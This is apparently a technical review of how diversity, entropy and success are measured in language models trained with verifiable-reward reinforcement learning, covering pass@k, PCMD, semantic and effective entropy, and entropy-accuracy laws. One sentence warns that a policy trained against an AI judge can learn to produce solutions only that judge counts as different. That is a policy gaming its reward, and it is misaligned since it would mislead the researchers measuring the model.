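In the worst case this procedure compares every pair of outputs, but the classifier is small and each comparison is quick. On 300 hand-labelled outputs, its accuracy was 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's groupings with those produced by an entailment classifier, a language model and embedding clustering. None of the three methods was closest to the person's groupings on every score.

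Those questions had short answers. Entailment is a doubtful criterion for mathematics, because everything in a correct solution follows from the problem, so strictly speaking any two correct solutions entail each other, whatever methods they use. A classifier can also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, in which case the groups depend on the order of comparison. Kernel language entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes, avoids yes-or-no grouping by using graded similarities. Its final step is the logarithm of the Vendi formula.

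Estimates of semantic entropy from samples can go wrong in two ways. One is to give every group equal weight, as Kuhn and colleagues do when they average $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups found, a result they describe as unbiased. In the Paris example this gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33, because the rare answer counts as much as the common one. The other is to weight each sampled trajectory by its probability. Probabilities of long trajectories can differ by a factor of $e^{20}$ or more, so one sample may take nearly all the weight and push the estimate towards zero. Using the share of samples in each group avoids both problems. Counting works for groups because they repeat across samples, which whole trajectories rarely do.

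### Equations and final answers

The distinct-equations measure is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. Computing it requires only a parser. Changes to the surrounding prose don't affect it, but a rearranged equation, such as $mx - y + b = 0$ for $y = mx + b$, counts as new unless the parser recognises the two as equivalent. A solution written entirely in words does not affect the ratio because it adds no equations to either count.

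Answer entropy ignores the working altogether:

$$H_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{a} p(a) \ln p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of trajectories that end in answer $a$. The eight attempts at 17 × 24 in the earlier example gave 408 three times, 398 twice, and 404, 400 and 388 once each. Their answer entropy is 1.49 nats, equivalent to about 4.5 equally common answers. The only extra work is recognising when answers written differently, such as 0.5 and 1/2, are the same.

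Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) group responses by final answer in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. They call the entropy over these groups semantic entropy, so readers can't tell from the name alone which grouping rule a paper used. They interpret high values as a sign of diverse reasoning paths, but a policy that uses one method and makes many different arithmetic mistakes also has high answer entropy. On problems with one right answer, answer entropy measures disagreement among final answers, and it usually falls as accuracy rises.

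### Solution modes and approaches

For some tasks, the program that checks correctness can also identify the solution. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench, a benchmark with five kinds of problem and a rule for each:

| Problem | Two correct outputs are the same mode if they have the same |
|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | colour at every vertex |
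| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | expression, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product |
| Writing a function that returns factors | return values on the test inputs |
| Solving an equation by a list of operations | sequence of intermediate equations |
| Planning a meal under constraints | set of ingredients |

The labels are deterministic and require no second model. They are also used to compute PCMD, the probability that two correct samples belong to different solution modes. However, someone must write a rule for each kind of task, and the rule can draw distinctions that don't matter. In the arithmetic task, $(3 + 6) + 9$ and $3 + (6 + 9)$ count as different modes unless one adopts a coarser rule.

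d'Aliberti and colleagues tried such coarser rules. In the factor task, they merged each factor $d$ of $n$ with its partner $n/d$. Under the original rule, one training method had produced 0.43 more modes per eight samples than another at the second difficulty level, and 0.42 more at the third. Under the coarser rule, the differences were 0.08 and zero. Results for the other tasks were less sensitive, but a claim about lost or gained modes should say whether it survives a reasonable change of rule.

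Free-form mathematical reasoning has no such checker. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, therefore use a language model as a judge to sort correct solutions by approach. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, for example with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution
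- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometric construction

The judge, GPT-5.2, sorts up to eight solutions at a time, and then sorts one representative of each resulting group to merge groups across batches. Suppose there are $M$ correct solutions to a problem, $n_i$ of them using approach $i$. The expected number of approaches among $N$ solutions picked at random from these is

$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_i \left[1 - \binom{M-n_i}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}\right]$$

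Each term is the chance that approach $i$ appears at least once. Fixing the number of correct solutions keeps a policy from scoring higher just because it is right more often.

### A worked example

Here are four correct solutions to 17 × 24, the second a paraphrase of the first:

1. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 340 + 68 = 408.
2. Break 24 into 20 and 4. Multiplying each part by 17 gives 340 + 68 = 408.
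3. 17 × 25 = 425 and 17 × 1 = 17, so the answer is 425 − 17 = 408.
4. Doubling 17 and halving 24 gives 34 × 12 = 408.

If we count each word, number and symbol as a token and ignore punctuation, solutions 1 and 2 share 4 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) that appear in either solution, a distance of 0.87. Solutions 1 and 3 also have 31 bigrams between them and share 7, a distance of 0.77.

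| Set | Mean bigram distance | Distinct equations | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.88 | 3 |

Bigram distance puts the paraphrases farther apart than two solutions that split 24 differently. Counting distinct equations gives the correct order, but only because solutions 1 and 2 both contain 340 + 68 = 408. If solution 2 had 68 + 340 = 408 instead and the parser compared strings, the paraphrases would also score 1.00. Answer entropy is zero for every set.

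The approach counts include splitting 24 into 20 + 4 and into 25 − 1 as separate methods. A judge with a stricter standard for difference could merge them, since both multiply 17 by the parts of 24, and the whole set would then have two approaches instead of three. Under either rule, solutions 1 and 2 are at least as alike as 1 and 3, so bigram distance is wrong to place 1 and 2 farther apart.

### Testing the measures against human labels

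Lee and colleagues collected human judgments to find out how common such errors are. For each of 20 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, they chose four pairs of correct solutions, two pairs that used the same approach and two that used different approaches. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the 80 pairs, with two annotators per pair. They were asked only whether two correct solutions share an approach, which avoids the known problem that people often confuse variety with quality when they rate diversity in general.

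The two annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from coin flips. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the definition is harder to apply in some fields. The authors settled the disagreements, and the judge matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. With so few pairs, the judge's 85% is not clearly different from the annotators' 80%.

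The judge was much more reliable on clear cases than the average suggests, and much less reliable on borderline ones. It differed from the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both agreed. On the 16 disputed pairs, it matched the final label only 6 times, so its verdicts on borderline cases are weak evidence.

Bigram and embedding distance were large for some pairs of trajectories that took the same approach and small for some pairs that took different approaches. Lee and colleagues trace these errors to two sources.

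The first is shared scaffolding, meaning the restated conditions, common set-up steps and answer formatting that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach. To measure it, they took each word in a solution, found the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaged these shares. The median was 61%. On problems above the median, both distances were much worse at telling approaches apart, because little of the text reflected the approach.

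Paraphrase is the other source. The researchers rewrote solutions while keeping the approach, sometimes changing only local wording or notation. Even these local changes pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than the original different-approach pairs. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since only the same-approach pairs were rewritten. It shows that paraphrase can easily obscure differences in approach, but not how often this happens in ordinary samples.

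A larger test used solutions from three base models to problems that can be solved by at least three approaches. For each problem, the judge sorted the correct solutions by approach, and the researchers formed pairs of four-solution sets in which one set contained exactly one more approach than the other. They then counted how often a measure gave the more diverse set the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

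| Tier | Less diverse set | More diverse set | Added share of solution pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 approach | 2 approaches | 4 in 6 |
| 2 | 2 approaches | 3 approaches | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 3 approaches | 4 approaches | 1 in 6 |

They tested bigram distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance, distinct equations and reasoning path divergence. The last uses a language model to break solutions into steps and compares the embeddings of the steps. All five performed well in tier 1 and much worse in tiers 2 and 3. The result held with other embedding models and on OlympiadBench, a harder problem set.

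Part of this drop comes from how many pairs change at each step. As the last column shows, moving from one approach to two changes four of the six pairs in a set, while each later step changes only one. A noisy distance would therefore do worse in the upper tiers even if it judged every pair equally well. The labels also came from the judge, whose mistakes matter most where the sets differ least. But the measures were also unreliable on single pairs, where neither step size nor averaging has any effect. On single pairs, embedding distance was the weakest of the three measures tested, and reasoning path divergence did no better than bigrams despite needing more computation.

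A rise in one of these scores can therefore show that a policy has gone from one approach to several, but it is poor evidence of a change from two to three.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what kind of repetition would be a problem:

- **Monitoring a training run:** answer entropy and bigram distance, because the trajectories already exist and both are almost free. Neither supports a claim about methods.
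- **Short factual answers:** semantic entropy.
- **Stories, advice and other open-ended text:** the Vendi score or another embedding measure, with an embedding model suited to the kind of variety in question. If readers mind repeated phrases, add an n-gram measure.
- **Programs, plans and puzzles:** an executable checker, if someone can write a sensible rule.
- **Methods in mathematics:** a judge, applied only to correct solutions.

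Using a judge is affordable. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per policy to sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems, and about $110 beforehand to find suitable problems. This filtering matters because many problems allow only one approach. Only 0.7% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, passed their filter, compared with 33% in MATH and 49% in OlympiadBench. Finding only one approach to an easy problem may therefore reflect the problem rather than the policy.

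Bias in the judge is a harder issue. With a simple prompt, the judge counted solutions as different when they differed only in notation or an extra verification step, so the final prompt tells it to treat doubtful cases as the same approach. Absolute counts therefore depend on the prompt as well as the policy. They also depend on which model is the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human labels as often as GPT-5.2 overall, but less often on the clear cases (89% against 97%). For the base model, GPT-5.2 found 2.30 approaches per 16 correct solutions and Claude Sonnet 5 found 2.13. For one model after reinforcement learning, the figures were 1.52 and 1.76. Both judges found fewer approaches after training, but the drop was 0.78 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 with Claude Sonnet 5.

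A comparison between checkpoints should use the same judge and prompt throughout, and be repeated with a second judge to check whether the difference keeps the same direction. A few dozen hand-labelled pairs from the task will show whether the judge agrees with the user about which trajectories are different. The judge must not be used in the training reward, because a policy can learn to produce solutions that only that judge considers different.

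## Measuring success and the diversity of correct answers separately

Reinforcement learning usually changes both a policy's success rate and the variety of its outputs. A measure that responds to both can rise while the correct answers become more alike. Pass@k, which some papers treat as a sign of diversity, has this flaw. So does another popular measure, the number of different correct answers in a set of samples.

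### pass@k and its estimator

pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled trajectories succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to test Codex, a model for writing Python. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

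The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw $k$ samples and check whether any is correct. This gives either 0 or 1 for each problem, which is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain only failures. Suppose 2 of 16 samples are correct and $k = 4$. There are 1,820 ways to choose four samples, and 1,001 of them include neither correct sample, so the estimate is $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$. Any four samples are four independent attempts, so each set gives an unbiased estimate. Averaging over all the sets keeps the estimate unbiased and removes much of the noise.

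Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the first formula gives 0.41 here. This estimate is too low on average, and the error can be large when $k$ is close to $n$. With a true success rate of 0.1 and 16 samples, pass@16 is 0.81, but the estimate averages 0.66.

The estimator also requires independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises setting $n$ to the number of test cases for a single program. Those tests all run on one attempt, so the formula doesn't apply.

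### Why pass@k does not measure diversity

For one problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate $p$. A policy that succeeds half the time has a pass@4 of 0.94 whether its correct solutions all use the same method or each use a different one. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that the metric ignores the diversity of correct solutions. But *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes pass@k as emphasising a model's ability to generate diverse correct solutions, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes it in almost the same way.

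One argument for their reading, that near-copies are wasted attempts, depends on the attempts' successes being correlated. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that $k$ attempts whose successes have correlation $r$ are worth about $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent ones, so eight attempts with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth fewer than two. But separate samples from one policy on one prompt are statistically independent no matter how similar they look, so $r$ is zero. Correlation appears when someone pools several problems, because a success suggests that the problem was easy. It can also appear when attempts share something random, such as a sampled opening.

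The formula also implies that if one policy or temperature beats another on a single problem at $k = 1$, it beats it at every $k$. Yet Chen and colleagues found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. This difference can only come from averaging over problems, although they attribute it to more diverse samples. Presumably the higher temperature lowers success on problems the model mostly solves, which barely reduces pass@100, and raises it on some that the model almost never solves, which increases pass@100 a great deal.

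### How the average can fall while pass@1 rises

Suppose a policy solves each of two problems 30% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time.

| Average over both problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| pass@2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| pass@8 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| pass@64 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| pass@256 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

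Average pass@1 rises by half, while average pass@8 falls by 40 points. The success rate on the first problem is already too high for extra attempts to add much, and all eight attempts usually fail on the second. Someone who needs every attempt to work would still prefer the trained policy, because the probability that all eight attempts succeed (pass^8) rises from almost zero to 0.22 on average.

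In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K. The average success rate rose, but success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 and 1, and pass@k fell at larger $k$. They attribute this to the model almost always giving the same answer to a given problem, which made it almost always right on some problems and almost always wrong on others.

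They also prove an upper limit on average pass@k:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \left(b^2 + v\right)^{k/2}$$

Here $b$ is the average failure rate and $v$ is the variance of the success rate across problems. The inequality is exact at $k = 2$ but can be very loose at larger $k$, so it doesn't quite support Dang and colleagues' claim that the growing variance directly explains the drop in pass@k. In the two-problem example, the bound at $k = 8$ stays at 0.94 while the actual average falls to 0.54. At large $k$, average pass@k depends mostly on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

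A fall in average pass@k can mean that the policy's final answers have become less varied. But pass@k doesn't measure whether the policy still has several ways of solving the problems it gets right.

### Counting distinct correct answers

A more direct approach is to count the solution modes among the correct samples. Let $P$ be the success probability and $q_c$ the share of correct outputs that belong to mode $c$. The expected number of different correct modes in $K$ samples, which d'Aliberti and colleagues call distinct@K, is

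$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_c \left[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\right]$$

Each term is the probability that mode $c$ appears at least once. Because $P$ is in every term, a policy can score higher just by being right more often. Suppose a problem has four solution modes and a policy succeeds 10% of the time, with its correct outputs spread evenly over the four. Training raises its success rate to 90%, but 70% of the correct outputs now belong to one mode and 10% to each of the others.

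| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shares of correct outputs | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 0.73 | 2.59 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The expected number of distinct correct answers more than triples, even though the correct answers become much more alike. Before training, eight samples contain fewer than one correct output on average, so they can't contain many different correct answers.

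Both numbers are correct. Someone who draws eight samples and wants alternatives to choose from is better off after training, and distinct@8 reflects this. But it can't show whether training made the correct answers less diverse.

Fixing the number of correct samples, as Lee and colleagues do when they count approaches, solves the problem. Among eight correct samples, the expected number of modes falls from 3.60 to 2.71. Fu and colleagues used this method to compare two trained policies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They drew 32 samples per problem from each policy and kept the 441 problems on which both had at least eight correct. They then repeatedly picked eight correct samples at random from each policy and counted the groups of similar solutions. The result covers only problems that both policies solve fairly often.

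### PCMD and its limits

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two correct samples belong to different solution modes:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

The formula for PCMD does not include the success probability. Ecologists use the same formula, the Gini–Simpson index, to measure species diversity. PCMD is 0 if every correct output belongs to one mode and $1 - 1/m$ if correct outputs are spread evenly over $m$ modes, so $1/(1-\text{PCMD})$ is an effective number of modes. In the example, this number falls from 4 to 1.9.

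The estimator is the share of pairs of correct samples that differ. With $n_c$ correct samples in mode $c$ and $n_+$ in total,

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)}$$

Three of the eight attempts at 17 × 24 in the first section were correct. Two of these split 24 into 20 + 4, and one used 25 − 1. Two of the three possible pairs of correct attempts use different methods, so the estimate is 0.67. Putting the observed shares of 2/3 and 1/3 into the first formula gives only 0.44, because that formula also pairs each attempt with itself.

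PCMD can rank models differently from pass@k. On ModeBench, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol had near-perfect pass@8 but lower PCMD than much weaker Qwen models. However, PCMD is undefined, rather than zero, for a prompt with fewer than two correct samples, and with exactly two, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. At the example's initial success rate of 0.1, eight samples would include at least two correct ones only 19% of the time, while 32 samples would do so 84% of the time. d'Aliberti and colleagues treat an average as well supported if it covers at least 30 eligible prompts, and require at least 20 per policy when they compare training methods.

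Average PCMD can also fall because a policy solves more problems, since newly solved problems can become eligible for the average. Suppose a policy initially solves only 30 easy problems, with an average PCMD of 0.6. After training, it solves these with the same diversity and also solves 30 hard problems that have very few possible solutions, with an average PCMD of 0.2. Its overall average falls to 0.4, although its answers to the original problems are as diverse as before. d'Aliberti and colleagues normally average each policy over its own eligible prompts, and they acknowledge that differences can partly reflect which prompts qualify. Comparing policies only on prompts that are eligible for both avoids this, but leaves out the newly solved ones.

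PCMD measures concentration, so it can't distinguish a rare mode from one that has disappeared. If one mode has 97% of the correct outputs and three others have 1% each, PCMD is 0.06, close to the value for a single mode. Testing whether the rare modes remain requires drawing many more samples and counting the modes directly, or measuring solution coverage where the full set of solutions is known.

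The measured diversity of correct answers also depends on the checker and, as the previous section explained, on the rule for grouping answers into modes. In a blinded audit by Fu and colleagues, 92.5% of the trajectories with correct final answers from a GRPO-trained policy were logically sound. If the rule groups solutions by method, some of the remaining 7.5% could count as extra modes even though they reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

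### Effective entropy

Another approach is to change what entropy counts. The effective entropy that Fu and colleagues propose has the same form as sequence entropy but includes only trajectories that the checker accepts:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y \mid x)\ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct trajectory and 0 for an incorrect one.

The argument for leaving out incorrect trajectories is that there are far more ways to be wrong than right. A policy can raise its sequence entropy by making more kinds of mistakes, and token entropy has the same weakness because correctness depends on the whole trajectory. In one comparison run, which used a method that weakens updates on unlikely tokens, token entropy rose sharply after about 150 steps while average accuracy and pass@32 levelled off or fell.

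The name suggests a measure of diversity among correct trajectories, but the formula gives something else. Let $Z$ be the total probability of correct trajectories, which is pass@1. Among correct trajectories alone, $y$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x)/Z$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$H_{\text{eff}} = Z\,H_{\text{correct}} - Z \ln Z$$

where $H_{\text{correct}}$ is the entropy of the distribution over correct trajectories. Effective entropy therefore depends on success as well as spread, as Fu and colleagues state in an appendix.

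If we treat each mode in the four-mode example as a single trajectory, $H_{\text{correct}}$ falls from 1.39 to 0.94 nats, while effective entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.94 nats.

The success rate matters even more when trajectories are long. The term $-Z \ln Z$ is never more than 0.37 nats, so effective entropy is approximately the success rate times the entropy of correct trajectories. If that entropy stays at 300 nats, raising the success rate from 0.4 to 0.6 raises effective entropy from about 120 to 180 nats. This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Fu and colleagues found lower effective entropy in a run with surging token entropy than in a run with an ordinary entropy bonus, and concluded that the extra entropy went into incorrect outputs. But the run with surging token entropy was also less accurate, which by itself lowers effective entropy.

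Effective entropy can still be a reasonable training objective, since success and variety are both desirable. For measurement, one can recover the conditional part:

$$H_{\text{correct}} = \frac{H_{\text{eff}}}{Z} + \ln Z$$

We can estimate the entropy of the correct trajectories by averaging the total negative log-probability of each correct sample and adding the logarithm of the success rate. This separates diversity from success, but like any entropy over whole trajectories, it mostly reflects wording and length.

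### Separating removed errors from lost alternatives

A policy that stops making mistakes will usually produce less varied outputs, which is rarely undesirable. Comparing the diversity of all outputs with the diversity of correct ones helps to distinguish the variety lost by removing mistakes from a loss of correct alternatives.

In the four-mode example, suppose that every wrong output is different. The probability that two random outputs differ is then 0.998 before training and 0.579 afterwards, a fall of 0.42. If training had raised success to 0.9 but kept the four modes equally common, this probability would still have fallen by 0.20, to 0.798. Overall diversity can therefore fall even when correct answers remain equally diverse.

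Karouzos and colleagues make this comparison with embedding distance. They compute the average distance between all 16 outputs for a prompt, then between only the correct outputs when there are at least two. They treat the part of the drop in distance that remains among correct outputs as genuine narrowing, and the rest as the removal of errors. For the Olmo 3 models, the part that remained ranged from under 10% of the drop on one programming benchmark to 83% on instructions with checkable requirements.

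These percentages are only a rough guide, because the fall can be split in more than one way. In the four-mode example, PCMD falls by 0.27, which is 64% of the overall fall of 0.42. If we raise success first and then concentrate the modes, the second step accounts for 52%. The two percentages differ because overall diversity also includes pairs with one correct and one incorrect output, and the number of these pairs changes with the success rate. The percentage also becomes unstable when the overall fall is small. It is safer to report both diversity figures before and after training, and to treat the fall among correct outputs as the evidence for lost alternatives.

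### Uncertainty over problems

As with entropy, extra samples from the same problems reduce the uncertainty in an average success rate only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of average pass@1 over $M$ problems with $N$ attempts each:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

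Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rate across problems. More attempts per problem shrink only the second term. Suppose a test draws 30 problems, the number in AIME 2025, from a population where the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The standard error is 9.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem, 7.4 with 16, and 7.3 with unlimited attempts.

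This uncertainty applies to claims about problems of that kind in general. For a claim about those 30 problems alone, the first term disappears, and more attempts do reduce the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu also note that the formula assumes the problems are drawn independently, which may not be true of a hand-picked benchmark.

When comparing two policies, it is better to compute the difference on each problem and then resample the problems to get a confidence interval. Because both policies are tested on the same problems, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. This interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs, so a claim that one training method beats another also requires several runs of each.

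### A reporting recipe

To compare two checkpoints:

1. Draw the same number of samples from each on the same held-out problems, with the same temperature, top-p and length cap. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Matched settings show what training changed. To choose a model for repeated sampling, also tune the temperature for each model and value of $k$, using separate problems.
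2. Report pass@1 and pass@k at several values of $k$, using the unbiased estimator. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) draws 256 samples per problem and doubles $k$ from 1 to 256. The largest values are less reliable, since at $k = n$ the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1. They may also leave little room for a difference: the base model in that study already had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500.
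3. Report one measure of diversity among correct outputs, such as PCMD or the number of modes in a fixed number of correct samples. State the rule for modes, the minimum number of correct samples and how many problems qualified for both checkpoints.
4. If the claim is that training reduced diversity, give the same measure over all outputs as well.
5. Give an interval over problems for every difference, and say how many training runs the comparison covers.

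## Reading entropy and success together during training

Most training systems plot mean token entropy and average reward at every step, so these two curves are usually the first evidence of how a run is going. In plain RLVR, entropy tends to fall while success rises. This pattern alone doesn't establish that the policy must lose entropy to improve, or that it can't improve once its entropy has run out.

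### A fitted law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, expressed this pattern as a formula:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is mean token entropy on training prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The researchers trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. The main fits come from GRPO, but two other algorithms, RLOO and PRIME, gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

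Under the formula, accuracy rises linearly as $e^H$, the effective number of choices per token, falls towards 1. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, predicted accuracy is 25% at 0.6 nats, 47% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. The value at zero entropy, $b - a$, is the predicted ceiling, so a run at 0.1 nats would have only 3 points left to gain.

Entropy fell quickly in these experiments. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy over 2,400 gradient steps came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Using constants from the first 36 training steps, the formula predicted the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Because the formula predicts accuracy from entropy, a forecast for a later step requires either the entropy at that step or an assumption that it will be near zero.

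A close fit does not show that the policy had to give up entropy to gain accuracy. Suppose that entropy and the remaining gap to final accuracy both shrink by the same fraction at every step:

$$H(t) = H_0 e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad R(t) = R_\infty - c\,e^{-t/\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = R_\infty - \frac{c}{H_0}H$$

Accuracy is then an exact linear function of entropy, even if neither affects the other. At low entropies $e^H$ is nearly linear in $H$, so the law of Cui and colleagues would fit this run almost perfectly. Finding out whether success requires a loss of entropy takes an experiment that changes the entropy and measures the effect on accuracy.

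Later in the same paper, Cui and colleagues intervened on entropy with a method that restrains updates on a small fraction of tokens. The method kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where ordinary GRPO flattened out. Yet average accuracy over seven benchmarks was higher than with GRPO, at 40.6% against 38.6% for a seven-billion-parameter model and 52.2% against 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. They saw no relationship between entropy and performance once they intervened, and they acknowledge that the law may not be universal. The ceiling is therefore best read as a forecast of where a run will level off if entropy is not controlled.

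### Holding entropy near its starting level

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 0.37 nats, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. In one run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below that level and increased the bonus until entropy recovered. Entropy fell sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around 0.37 nats while accuracy kept rising.

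The table compares this run with the best uncontrolled GRPO run on AIME 2024. Accuracy is the average over 64 samples per problem, which estimates pass@1.

| | Before training | Uncontrolled GRPO | Entropy held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 10.0% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Mean accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks | 20.4% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| Mean pass@64, same benchmarks | 68.4% | 71.3% | 73.8% |
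| LiveCodeBench accuracy (programming) | 3.6% | 12.4% | 6.3% |

Accuracy on AIME 2024 more than tripled with little lasting change in entropy, which is strong evidence that success can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. The result is much weaker evidence that high entropy improves accuracy. The 2.6-point advantage over the uncontrolled run amounts to less than one problem out of 30, and the uncontrolled run scored 7 points higher on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition.

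The gap on LiveCodeBench is larger. Jin and colleagues computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy across their trained models. On LiveCodeBench the correlation was −0.89, so models with lower entropy tended to program better, even though they were trained only on mathematics. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, it was 0.63, and on the five mathematics benchmarks it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. When they used pass@64 instead of average accuracy, the correlation was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, between 0.13 and 0.59, but negative on LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval.

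Entropy is therefore a poor proxy for accuracy, even when the model and the training data stay the same. The programming result could partly come from sampling noise, since one badly chosen token can break a program. If so, a high-entropy policy should recover much of the difference at a lower sampling temperature. Testing this takes little compute and should come before concluding that the policy is worse at programming.

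### Entropy and confidence in wrong answers

Jin and colleagues also compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses higher probability. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which pushes entropy down, made this worse, while positive bonuses reduced it. The lower a model's entropy, the more overconfident it was.

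The overconfidence is clear, but the narrower gap is harder to interpret. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so the gap tends to shrink whenever a policy becomes more certain about everything. Suppose the average rises from −0.30 to −0.02 for correct responses and from −0.40 to −0.04 for incorrect ones. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.02, but if the spread within each group has shrunk in proportion, log-probability separates correct from incorrect responses as well as it did before. A better test is how often a randomly chosen correct response has a higher log-probability than a randomly chosen incorrect response to the same problem. This is worth measuring before and after training if the model's confidence will be used to select answers.

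### Rewarding low entropy

The opposite intervention is to reward certainty regardless of correctness. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six instruction-tuned models with GRPO, using negative mean token entropy as the only reward. Accuracy rose for every model on all five benchmarks they tested. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11% to 27%.

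Some of this gain came from learning to format answers as the marking program expects. The researchers also trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. The unweighted average accuracy over the 30 combinations rose from 39.9% to 42.7% with the format reward and to 45.6% with the entropy reward, so formatting could account for about half of the gain. The entropy reward did better in 25 of the 30 combinations.

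On four of the five benchmarks, the models trained on the test problems without seeing the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training problems. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward by 10 points for Mistral-7B, but by no more than 1 point for any other model, and it did slightly worse for three of them. The evidence that rewarding certainty improves reasoning on new problems is therefore weak.

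In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues followed similar training for longer. They rewarded low token entropy and two related measures of certainty in Qwen base models, with 128 problems per update. Accuracy generally rose for up to 20 steps, then declined, eventually falling below the starting model's. Some runs broke down completely, and their responses suddenly became much shorter. Most of the early gain came from better instruction following, and only a little from better reasoning. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" also became rarer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that losing the reasoning steps these words mark explains the decline. Only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout.

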